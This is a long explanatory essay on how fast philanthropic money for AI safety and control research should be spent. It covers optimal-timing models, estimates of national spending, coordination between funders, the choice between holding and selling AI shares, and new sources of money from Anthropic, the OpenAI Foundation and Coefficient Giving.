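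With a median of seven years until AI arrives and a realistic spread of dates around it, the recommended schedule in the model is to give about 20% of the money in the first year and less each year after. Dividing the money evenly over seven years would mean giving only 14% in the first year. Uncertainty raises the first gift because the possibility that only three or four years remain adds more to it than the possibility of 20 years takes away. Dickens recommends recalculating before each year's donations, since the fact that AI hasn't arrived yet is new evidence about when it will.

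The newer model leaves out investment returns. One reader thought this was a serious gap and suggested expecting 50% to 100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. One of the reader's examples was Aschenbrenner's fund, which suffered its heavy losses that July. Dickens, who normally assumes 5% after inflation, answered that a few years of very high returns don't predict more, and that stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

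### A model with money, research and influence

The most detailed published schedule comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to make it as likely as possible that AGI goes well. The funder has stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year by

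M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

where x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and on influence, in millions of dollars. The return, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. It is high at first because it includes the growth of the donor community as well as investment gains.

Returns diminish steeply because the exponents are small. Doubling the research produced in a year takes ten times as much money, and doubling the influence gained takes 32 times as much. That alone is a strong reason to spread spending over many years.

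Influence loses value at a rate of 0.25 a year, which halves it in 2.8 years, because the AI company a funder has influence over may fall behind its rivals. Research loses value at a rate of only 0.03 a year, which halves it in 23 years. But influence makes it easier to gain more influence, because people listen to those they already trust. The gain from spending is proportional to I^0.3, where I is the funder's current influence, so a funder with twice as much influence gains 23% more influence from the same spending.

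The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022. They expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as companies, governments and others compete to shape AI, which would make influence cost 50 times as much as in 2015. Their 90% range for that increase was 10 to 1,000 times.

Research and influence combine into one number, preparedness:

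S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The stocks of research and influence can each partly make up for a shortage of the other. A funder with 100 units of each has a preparedness of 100, while one with 200 units of research and no influence has only 36, because good research does little if no AI developer uses it.

If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

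(The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the "1 /", a misprint that would give probabilities above 1.) The S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, is steepest at S₀, where the chance of success is 50%, and flattens out near 100%. l sets how steep the curve is.

Cook and Corlouer define easy, medium and hard versions of the problem. If AGI arrived in the first year, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy version, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard. Raising that chance to 50% would take about 5, 22 and 64 more units of preparedness, respectively.

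Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the funder maximises an average over all possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at date t. The last factor takes off about 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

In the two-period model, ordinary calculus finds one number, x. Here the funder needs two whole curves, for research and influence spending at every date up to 2100. Optimal control, the branch of mathematics for such problems, gives each stock a shadow price (v), which is how much one more unit of it at a given date would add to U. On the best schedule, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder saves it, spends it on research or spends it on influence:

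v_M = v_R × 0.3x_R^(−0.7) = v_I × 0.2c × x_I^(−0.8) × I^0.3

If the left side were larger at some date, the funder should save more at that date. If one of the other terms were larger, the funder should spend more on the activity it represents. A computer searches for a pair of curves that keeps all the terms equal at every date and leaves no money unspent at the end. Cook and Corlouer warn that the search may find a schedule that no small change can improve but that isn't the best possible one.

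### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. After it comes the gain over a steady 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different averages for the hard cases in different places.)

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25%, gain 37.6% | 30%, gain 39.3% | 35%, gain 12.3% |
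| 2040 | 18%, gain 18.4% | 12%, gain 14.9% | 8%, gain 5.85% |
| 2050 | 15%, gain 11.8% | 10%, gain 12.0% | 5–6.5%, gain 1.55% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% would turn a 20% chance of success into 23%. In the model, starting with 10% more money improves the result by about 5%, and starting with 50% more improves it by 22%. A 15% gain from better timing is therefore worth about as much as starting with a third more money.

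Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, so they concluded that it should spend faster in every case. The advantage over a fund that spends exactly what it earns each year, and so stays the same size, is smaller, usually 5% to 15%. In the hard version with a median of 2050, the choice of schedule hardly matters.

A harder alignment problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, because much work remains and savings have no time to grow. If AGI is far off, it is a reason to spend more slowly, because the money can grow first and fund more work when that work matters most. Funders who agree that alignment is very hard may therefore want opposite schedules because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

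Research and influence each get roughly half of the spending this decade. Influence spending falls faster after 2030, probably because its price has risen so much by then.

### When to save and when to bet on early AI

In the model, saving is rarely the best choice for someone who expects AGI soon. It can be best if almost nothing can be done should AGI come soon, so that the money is more useful in the worlds where it comes late. In one such case, the median date is 2030, but the chance of success is only 0.1% if AGI comes at once. At that point on the S-curve, a unit of preparedness adds about 1/250 as much to the chance of success as it does at even odds, so early spending achieves almost nothing unless it is enormous. For saving to be best, the fund must also be able to raise preparedness to the steep part of the curve within a few decades, other catastrophes must be unlikely in the meantime,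 and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

The opposite bet is to spend heavily now even though AGI will probably come late. It makes sense when research can't replace influence, and influence either fades quickly or is about to become much more expensive. Cook and Corlouer found such a case with a median AGI date of 2050 and medium difficulty. They wanted more work on this bet because funders can make it only now, whereas they can still bet on late AGI later.

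Both bets depend on how good the future would be in each case, which the model leaves out. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a funder should also consider the value of a future without an AI takeover, since this may depend on when AI arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grant lowers the risk of takeover by two percentage points if AI comes early and one if it comes late. If a rushed transition would make the future without a takeover 40% as good as in the late case, the grant does more good if AI comes late.

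### A late alarm

Cook and Corlouer also added a fire alarm, a short period before AGI in which funders know it is coming and can spend some of their remaining money. Compared with no alarm, the result improved by 36% if funders could spend 10% of their money over six months, and by 56% if they could spend 20% over a year. They kept these fractions small because funders might doubt the alarm, be unable to sell their assets quickly, or fail to make grants fast enough.

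In the model, the alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand, which weakens the case for saving until a warning sign appears. This result surprised Cook and Corlouer. They expected money to achieve less after the alarm, when only a few people inside AI companies might have the information needed for useful research. Earlier research and existing trust would make those last months more productive.

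The size of the gains isn't reliable. Cook has since called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and hasn't recalculated the results. The exponent on research spending falls from 0.3 before the alarm to 0.05 after it, and the effect of that change wrongly depends on the unit used to count money. If $100 million is entered as 100 (in millions), the lower exponent cuts what it achieves by about two-thirds, but if it is entered as 0.1 (in billions), the lower exponent raises what it achieves by almost 80%. The yearly rates in the table assume no alarm, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

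### About forty guesses

Users can set around 40 inputs in the model. Cook chose the default values and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more." Some of these choices matter a lot. For example, he guessed that if all research were about current language models, between 1% and 30% of it would still be useful for AGI in 2050. That implies research loses between 3% and 12% of its usefulness each year, and the model uses 3%, the most optimistic figure.

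In November 2022 Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for schedules that did well on average across them. Among plans that spend the same share every year, the best spent 4% to 6%. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These figures are preliminary, come from a small number of runs, and are probably lower because they allow for some spending after an alarm. Still, they are much closer than the 12% in the middle of the table to what Cook thought the community was already spending. The results therefore support spending somewhat faster more strongly than they support any of the very high rates.

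Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research that other people pay for, such as work at universities. The omission makes no difference if outsiders do very little research, and if they do nearly all of it, the funder's schedule has no effect anyway. Between these extremes, the funder would want to know which problems outsiders will neglect, but the model can't show this because it treats all research as a single stock.

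The model also holds the returns to spending constant from year to year. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, funders had too few staff to judge applications and too few good projects that could absorb large sums. A fund that raised its spending from 3% to 30% in one year might run out of worthwhile grants or get a reputation for waste. Some early spending could build the capacity to spend well later, but a model with fixed returns leaves out this benefit.

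Their second model addresses part of this problem. It combines money, skills, people and trust into one stock of capacity, which grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Each year the community decides how much capacity to use up on immediate work that soon goes out of date. It should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year in the near term if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if the median is 2030. These rates are lower because hiring and training count here as growth, not spending. A funder comparing its budget with a recommended rate has to check which spending the rate covers.

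Two more simplifications bias the schedule in opposite directions. The model counts preparedness only on the day AGI arrives, which undervalues early work, since in Gan's timing model research also protects people in the dangerous months before. The model also treats money left over after AGI as worthless, which favours spending everything. Cook guesses that capital most likely won't be useful by then and that faster giving makes sense. A funder who disagrees should spend more slowly, as in Dickens's first model.

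### What has changed since 2022

The forecast is the input that has changed most. In October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040, then 18 years away. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that by April 2026 it was 2032. That is nearly as early as the 2030 row of the table, and it is only about six years away, whereas 2030 was about eight years away in 2022. The shorter timeline raises the spending rate.

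The amount of money available has changed too. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the hands of effective altruists, people who try to give where it does the most good, and assigned about $4 billion of it to AI safety. More than half of the total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared weeks later when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Without it, their estimate of how fast the community's money had been growing drops from 21% a year to about 7%. In the model, less money and slower growth both lower the spending rate, because a poorer fund has to save before it can reach the steep part of the S-curve. Since then, gains on AI shares have created new fortunes, including the roughly $70 billion in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the $4 billion in the 2022 model, and the spending rate would rise again.

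The price of some kinds of influence has already risen beyond the top of the range in Cook and Corlouer's model. A given percentage of Anthropic, for example, costs about 1,400 times as much as it did in the company's early days. The price of training a future official has surely risen much less. An expected price rise is a reason to buy before it happens, so this reason now applies mainly to kinds of influence that are still cheap.

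AI may later do research cheaply, which is a reason to save instead. The 2022 model leaves this out because it keeps the cost of research constant.

A simpler model shows how much the forecast matters by itself. Let AI have the same chance, h, of arriving each year, let savings earn r, and let a year's results rise with spending to the power η. The goal is to have done as much research as possible, on average, when AI arrives. The best plan spends the same share of the fund each year:

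share = 1 − ((1 − h)(1 + r)^η)^(1/(1 − η))

As η approaches zero, the share approaches h, which is Trammell's rule. The table uses Cook and Corlouer's η of 0.3 for research.

| Years until the median date | Share to spend if savings earn 5% | Share to spend if savings earn 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Metaculus in 2022) | 3.4% | Nothing yet |
| 12 (Ord's latest forecast) | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 (Metaculus in April 2026) | 13.4% | 8.3% |
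| 3 | 26.6% | 22.3% |

With ordinary returns, the change in the Metaculus forecast alone raises the best spending rate about fourfold. High returns are a strong argument for saving if AI is 12 or more years away, but a weak one if it is three years away. The "nothing yet" result occurs because waiting another year always looks better if the fund earns 20% forever, which no real fund does. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, faster growth raises the spending rate, probably because a fund that expects to be very rich later gains little from more money near the top of the S-curve.

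The simple model leaves out influence, but the same assumption about when AGI arrives can be used to estimate how much value influence would retain until then. Suppose influence loses value at a rate of 0.25 a year. Under the 2022 forecast, influence bought that year would retain an average of 13% of its value when AGI arrived. Under the April 2026 forecast, influence bought today would retain 32%. For research, which loses value more slowly, the figure rises from 56% to 79%. Earlier AGI dates therefore make both more worth buying now, especially influence.

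### How much a whole society should spend

These models divide up a fixed sum but don't address whether it is large enough. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income the United States should spend, counting only the lives of people alive today. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

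The best share of income, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending) × (risk) × (value of life in years of consumption)

With deliberately cautious figures, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over ten years starts at 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

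Jones also varied how soon the danger comes. The country should spend 16.9% of GDP a year if it is five years off and 10.2% if it is 20 years off. Total spending is still larger in the later case, at about two years' worth of GDP compared with less than one, because the spending lasts longer.

When Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs, the best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was best to spend nothing. In most of those, the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Even in the main case, the best amount would be zero if spending were about a third as effective.

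The 15.8% figure depends on a guess, because nobody knows what a year's GDP spent on AI safety would achieve. The conclusion that spending should be at least 1% of GDP is more robust, since it held in 65% of the simulations. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

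Jones's model has no option to save, so it can't show when a donor should give. But if society should be spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as the model suggests, a few billion more from donors won't exhaust the useful work. A young field can still run short of good projects in a given year.

### One fund among many

Cook and Corlouer's rates are for all AI safety money combined, so a single fund that copies them ignores other funders. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied what happens when funders who differ in patience pay for the same thing. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders pay for everything early on, and the patient ones spend nothing until later. The impatient funders have an advantage because they can spend quickly and rely on the patient ones to cover the later years.

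For example, suppose that all AI safety funders together hold $10 billion and should spend 12% of it, or $1.2 billion, this year (these figures are invented). If the others are going to spend $400 million, a fund with $100 million should spend all of it this year, because the total will still be far too low. If the others are going to spend $2 billion, the fund should spend nothing. It should spend part of its money only if the others are going to spend between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion. So even when the field as a whole should spread its spending smoothly over the years, the best choice for a small fund can be to spend all or nothing this year. The four-factor test gives the same kind of answer.

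Several funds may all rush to fill the same funding gap, or each may hold back because it expects the others to pay. They can avoid both mistakes by telling one another before the year begins how much they plan to spend.

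## Holding or giving: the record of AI safety funders

Much of the money that could pay for AI control research belongs to people who own shares in AI companies. If they defer giving, they keep shares that may multiply in value within a year. But many other people who care about AI safety own these shares too, so if one holder gets rich this way, the other donors will as well.

### The case for selling in 2025

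In 2025 a group of AI safety advocates urged these shareholders to sell and to immediately give away most of the money they had set aside for AI safety. The advocates acknowledged that their case was one-sided, because they assumed their readers already knew the arguments for holding.

They expected far more money to arrive within a year or two. They estimated that people who cared about AI safety owned tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, largely because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Once the owners could sell, spending would jump and the best projects would no longer need another donor. In 2025, promising projects were still short of money. Safety advocates were spending only about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while major figures in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation.

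The advocates also argued that organisations grow like investments. A group that can hire this year can train more people, raise more money and make good use of a larger grant next year. As an invented example, suppose a research group produces one unit of useful work a year, and a large grant lets it double its output every year until it reaches ten units. If advanced AI is five years away, a grant today adds 29 units of work and a grant next year adds 20, so a saver would need 45% more money next year to do as much good. The saver would need 14% more if advanced AI is ten years away, and 175% more if it is three years away. Few groups can double their output every year, so these figures overstate the advantage of giving early.

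Political work may grow in a similar way. The advocates pointed out that Social Security began modestly, and that the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957 prepared the way for much stronger laws in 1964 and 1965. They also thought that money would influence politicians less once voters began choosing candidates by their views on AI. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because small laws that never led to larger ones are less likely to be remembered.

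### Waiting for a 40% return

One reader replied that donors would be wiser in a year and might regret their earlier donations. Someone else illustrated this idea with made-up numbers.

Suppose a donor's favourite project today is X, and the donor thinks $1 for X now does as much good as $1.70 for X in a year. If next year's money had to go to X, waiting would be worthwhile only with a return above 70%. But the donor will be free to choose another project, and by then may know of a much better one. Suppose the donor therefore values $1.40 of unrestricted money next year as highly as $1.70 restricted to X. Then a return above 40% is enough to justify waiting.

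Freedom to choose adds about 21% to the value of next year's money in this example (1.70 / 1.40 = 1.21). A 10% chance of finding a project three times as good as X would add about that much. Donors who expect to support the same few organisations next year should use a hurdle closer to 70%.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic closed at $87.64 a share on 23 November, four days after it began trading. To clear the 40% hurdle, a donor who held shares at that price would need them to be worth about $123 each a year later. At about $124.50, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund, which would then hold roughly $148 billion, twice its value on 23 November. A price slightly above the one that justifies waiting could therefore double the value of a fund that may support the same projects, and each donated dollar could then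 achieve less. Donors should set a higher hurdle for shares that other donors also own.

Holding paid off in the year after the advocates gave their advice. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Each share gained less than the company as a whole, because Anthropic had issued new shares, but even if a share only doubled, that is far above 40%. The advocates were right that much more money was coming, but a shareholder who ignored them still ended up with far more to give. This is one result from a company that did extraordinarily well, so it is weak evidence about the odds that shareholders faced in 2025 or face now.

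### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has decided to give now rather than wait. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* sets out the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

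| Year | Committed | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | At least 2.8 times |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Coefficient Giving has two main reasons for hurrying. First, many experts now think that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the head of these programmes also expects it sooner than before, partly because AI systems have become better at writing software. Second, Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so it values money they receive today more than money they receive in two years. This is close to the advocates' argument about growth, except that Coefficient Giving treats the coming money as a reason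 to build organisations that can use it.

It has also changed its approval process, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

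Because such grants cover several years, actual spending rises more slowly than the table suggests. The figures also don't show what the money achieved. Still, they allow a rough comparison with the spending models. The 2025 advocates guessed that Moskovitz would put perhaps half of his more than $10 billion into AI safety. If that comes to $5 billion, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from about 3% of the total in 2024 to 20% in 2026, or from the bottom of the models' recommended range to near the top. The true rate is probably lower, because Moskovitz and his wife were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, writes that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

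### Whether money or people are scarce

Some critics of the case for selling thought that a lack of money wasn't limiting spending. One argued that large funders could already have spent ten times as much, but hadn't because they feared risk and lacked skill at expanding grantmaking. If so, there was no particular reason to expect a large increase in spending in a year or two.

Coefficient Giving's experience partly supports this. Julian Hazell, who worked there, reported that its technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year while its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before, though it was assessing its own grants. If so, its earlier grantmaking was limited by a shortage of people to find and assess projects rather than a shortage of good projects. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people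 in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main constraint.

This shortage weakens the case for selling in one way. If new donors also lack people to assess projects, they will fund the good ones more slowly than the advocates feared, so a shareholder who waits is less likely to find them already funded. But the shortage strengthens the case for selling for anyone who can judge projects without waiting for those assessors. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main donor gives to AI safety, because it is not well placed to fund them itself. A small donor who funds one of these now isn't competing with the billions that new donors will bring.

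Money may also attract the people the field lacks. One person in the 2025 discussion had left safety work because many nonprofit jobs paid less than $120,000 a year. Another answered that many competent people would gladly do the work for under $50,000, and described a grantee who produced highly regarded research on a six-month grant of £10,000. They probably had different recruits in mind. Higher salaries help hire engineers whom AI companies also want, while small grants let beginners find out whether they are good at the work. With either, it takes a year or more to produce an experienced researcher, which is a reason to fund both before the large donors arrive.

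### The money still to come

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion without saying by when. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it made grants of about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of what it owned at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's restructuring created the foundation in its present form only in October 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same tax filing, reports that the foundation has approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that rate it would need almost 17 years to commit the $25 billion.

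Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to control research. Its three initial priority programmes include "AI resilience" and curing diseases. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and news organisations. Some safety groups couldn't accept the foundation's money, because evaluators such as METR, which tests OpenAI's models, have to stay independent.

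Anthropic's listing has made a comparable amount of money more certain, but that money is not yet available. The values below are for 23 November and are based mostly on figures that Canelakes collected.

| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | What stands between it and a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for paying it out |
| Shares pledged by staff | About $21 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
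| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | About $49 billion | Depends on the staff's gifts |
| Founders' pledges | About $118 billion | Not binding; founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its giving programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the staff's total equity at $232 billion, so they have pledged roughly a tenth of it.

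Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives AI's effects on jobs as an example. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing to ask the staff for money, according to Pollard. If 5% of the first three rows (an invented share) went to control research, that would be about $7 billion, or seven times Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments.

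A saver who wants to fund ordinary technical research should take seriously the risk that the new money will crowd that field. The new money may provide very little for lobbying or for criticism of AI companies, so the case for saving is different there. One critic of Anthropic fears that its employees' money will fill the field with technical researchers who never challenge the industry.

### FTX and promised money

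The AI safety field has already planned around one fortune that disappeared. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, may have doubled the funding available, and many people left paid jobs to start new organisations. FTX collapsed a few months later. Funding returned to roughly its old level, but many more people were competing for it, so funders rejected projects they would have supported before. One person who remembers the episode guesses that hundreds of people may have changed careers in ways they would regret without that money.

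Most of the expected donations still depend on the price of a single stock, although Anthropic is a different kind of company from FTX and its share value is public. A fall of two-thirds would cut the $144 billion in the first three rows of the table to $48 billion. The company calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so grantees can't rely on them to pay staff.

A funder that holds back because it expects other donors to give soon is relying on the same promise as a grantee who hires too early. If those donors don't give, good groups will have closed before the funder notices.

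Savings could reduce this risk while the funder waits. Suppose a saver with $2 million guarantees a year's salaries at organisations that expect money from Anthropic staff. The organisations can hire now, and if the expected gifts arrive, the saver keeps the $2 million. The saver should guarantee only what the fund can pay in full, because the gifts all depend on the same shares and would tend to fail together. Guaranteeing $8 million would be reckless even if each gift had only a 25% chance of failing.

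Cameron Meyer Shorb, a grantee who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. But in early 2025, more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### A funder who waited from 2019

A funder who agreed with Hanson in 2019 might have put the money into an ordinary index fund at the end of that year and now be ready to spend it on control research. We can apply the multiplication test to that choice in hindsight, though only some of its inputs are facts.

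| Input | Figure | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of an S&P 500 index fund to the end of 2025 | 2.3 times, or 1.8 after inflation | Measured |
| Chance, as seen from 2019, that the money would still be in time | 89% | Guess, from Christiano's forecast that year |
| Gain from knowledge | 2 times | Guess |
| Rise in Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments since 2024 | 6 times | Measured, but 2026 isn't over |
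| What crowding leaves of each dollar's effect | 29% to 100% | Guess |

The money did come in time, but a fair judgment of the decision has to count the risk the funder accepted. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance within ten years implies about 11% within seven, if the risk was the same each year.

The factors for returns, timing and knowledge multiply to about 3.2, so waiting was better if a dollar has kept more than 31% of its effect despite crowding. Cook and Corlouer's model assumes steeply diminishing returns, under which a sixfold rise in research spending reduces a dollar's effect to 29% of its earlier level. That brings the product to about 0.9, which makes spending in 2019 slightly better. If Hazell's colleagues were right that impact per dollar held steady as their grants grew, the product stays near 3.2 and waiting was clearly better. The verdict depends on how much crowding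 reduces a dollar's effect, which nobody has measured.

A bolder investor would have done far better. Someone in the 2025 discussion calculated that a mix of Google, Nvidia and TSMC shares, bought half with borrowed money, had returned about 64% a year since January 2021. By late 2025 that was roughly a tenfold gain, enough to outweigh a great deal of crowding. But the calculation uses companies chosen after they had done well. A funder who in 2019 expected advanced AI to be a century away would have had little reason to borrow money to buy their shares.

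The value of the knowledge gained by waiting is even harder to estimate. A funder in 2019 couldn't know that control research would centre on large language models. One who waited can now see the systems, test methods on them and choose among organisations with a track record. It seems modest to estimate that this knowledge doubles the value of each dollar, and some people would say it multiplies it by five or ten.

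Much of this knowledge exists because other funders gave early. Epoch AI could make good use of $68 million in 2026 because Coefficient Giving had supported it for the previous four years. If every funder had been saving since 2019, funders today would have more money but fewer capable groups to give it to.

The test also assumes that a 2019 grant produces a single piece of research and leads to no more, which is badly wrong for grants that fund training. In the earlier example of a researcher who spends one year training two others, the two trainees would have supplied ten researcher-years by now. Someone else would have had to pay their salaries, so this isn't a tenfold return on the grant. But if people have been scarcer than money for most of the period, the saver's biggest loss was probably the researchers who never entered the field.

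In its review of 2024, Coefficient Giving, which had been making grants in AI safety for about a decade, concluded that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff. This is some indirect evidence for spending sooner.

### What to hold while waiting

A funder who waits can use mission hedging, which means investing in assets that pay most in the futures where money for the cause is most useful. Someone who expects donations to matter most if AI arrives soon might hold AI shares, because a rapid advance in AI would probably also raise their price.

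In symbols, if V is the good that each dollar does and R is what each dollar grows to, the expected result is

E(V × R) = E(V) × E(R) + Cov(V, R)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when money grows most in the futures where it is most useful. A mission hedger may accept a lower average return to get a positive covariance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An index fund grows to 1.5 times its starting value in both cases. AI shares grow to 2.2 times their starting value if progress is fast and fall to 0.6 times if it is slow, so they average 1.4 times, slightly less than the index fund.

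| Good done by each dollar | Expected result, index fund | Expected result, AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 if AI is fast, 1 if slow | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 if AI is fast, 2 if slow | 2.25 | 1.7 |

AI shares are better in the first row and clearly worse in the second. The choice depends on whether a dollar does more good when AI advances quickly. Fast progress makes the problem more urgent, but it also leaves less time for research and enriches other donors who own AI shares. The 2025 advocates expected very high returns mostly in worlds where AI was close, and thought donors in those worlds would wish they had spent earlier. If they are right, AI shares may pay out when money is much less useful.

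So much of the field's wealth is in AI companies that safety groups will probably be short of money after a crash in AI shares. A small donor may therefore do better to hedge the opposite way, by holding government bonds that could keep those groups open. Such a reserve would have been valuable after FTX failed. The case for holding AI shares is stronger for a funder if no other funder holds them.

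Holding AI shares also gives a funder a conflict of interest, which matters most when its grantees have to criticise the company. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the personal profit when they transferred their stake, but a nonprofit that depends on the shares still has more to spend if the company does well. Buying shares in chipmakers or electricity suppliers instead would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a general slowdown in AI would hurt those companies too. A funder with a large holding could set aside cash for critics and evaluators, so that a fall in the share price doesn't threaten their grants.

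### Donor-advised funds

Many Anthropic employees may use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that manages other people's donations. The donor permanently gives up money or shares, can take a tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The money can stay invested in the meantime.

These accounts make it easy to put off the decision. Canelakes notes that they have no annual payout requirement, so a donor can receive an employer match and a tax break years before the money reaches a working charity.

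These accounts also take away part of the freedom that makes waiting worthwhile. Under US law, the money can go only to tax-exempt charities, which may do only limited lobbying, so it can't go to the 2025 advocates' favourite political groups. In the 40% example, a donor who could choose freely needed a return of 40%, and one who could fund only X needed 70%. A donor with money in one of these accounts needs a return somewhere between the two. The restriction matters little to a donor who is sure to fund technical research at universities and nonprofits, but a great deal to one who is saving to buy political influence.

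If a tax deduction lets a donor give 30% more, the restricted account is the better choice unless unrestricted money would do at least 1.3 times as much good per dollar. The advocates thought the best political work beat the best charities by more than that, but they had no measurements to support this.

One donor put a good part of their wealth into such an account and regretted it within a year, because they had come to believe that the best opportunities were political groups, not charities. They took this as evidence for waiting, since they had learned something important in a year. Someone replied that using the account was already a way of putting off the choice, and that the donor might have discovered the political groups earlier if they had tried to find the best use for the money at the time.

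Another reader suggested a swap in which the donor uses the account to support a charity that someone else had planned to fund, and that person gives the same amount to the political group. Both would need legal advice first and would have to trust each other, but the swap might free some of the money that Anthropic's staff are about to lock up.
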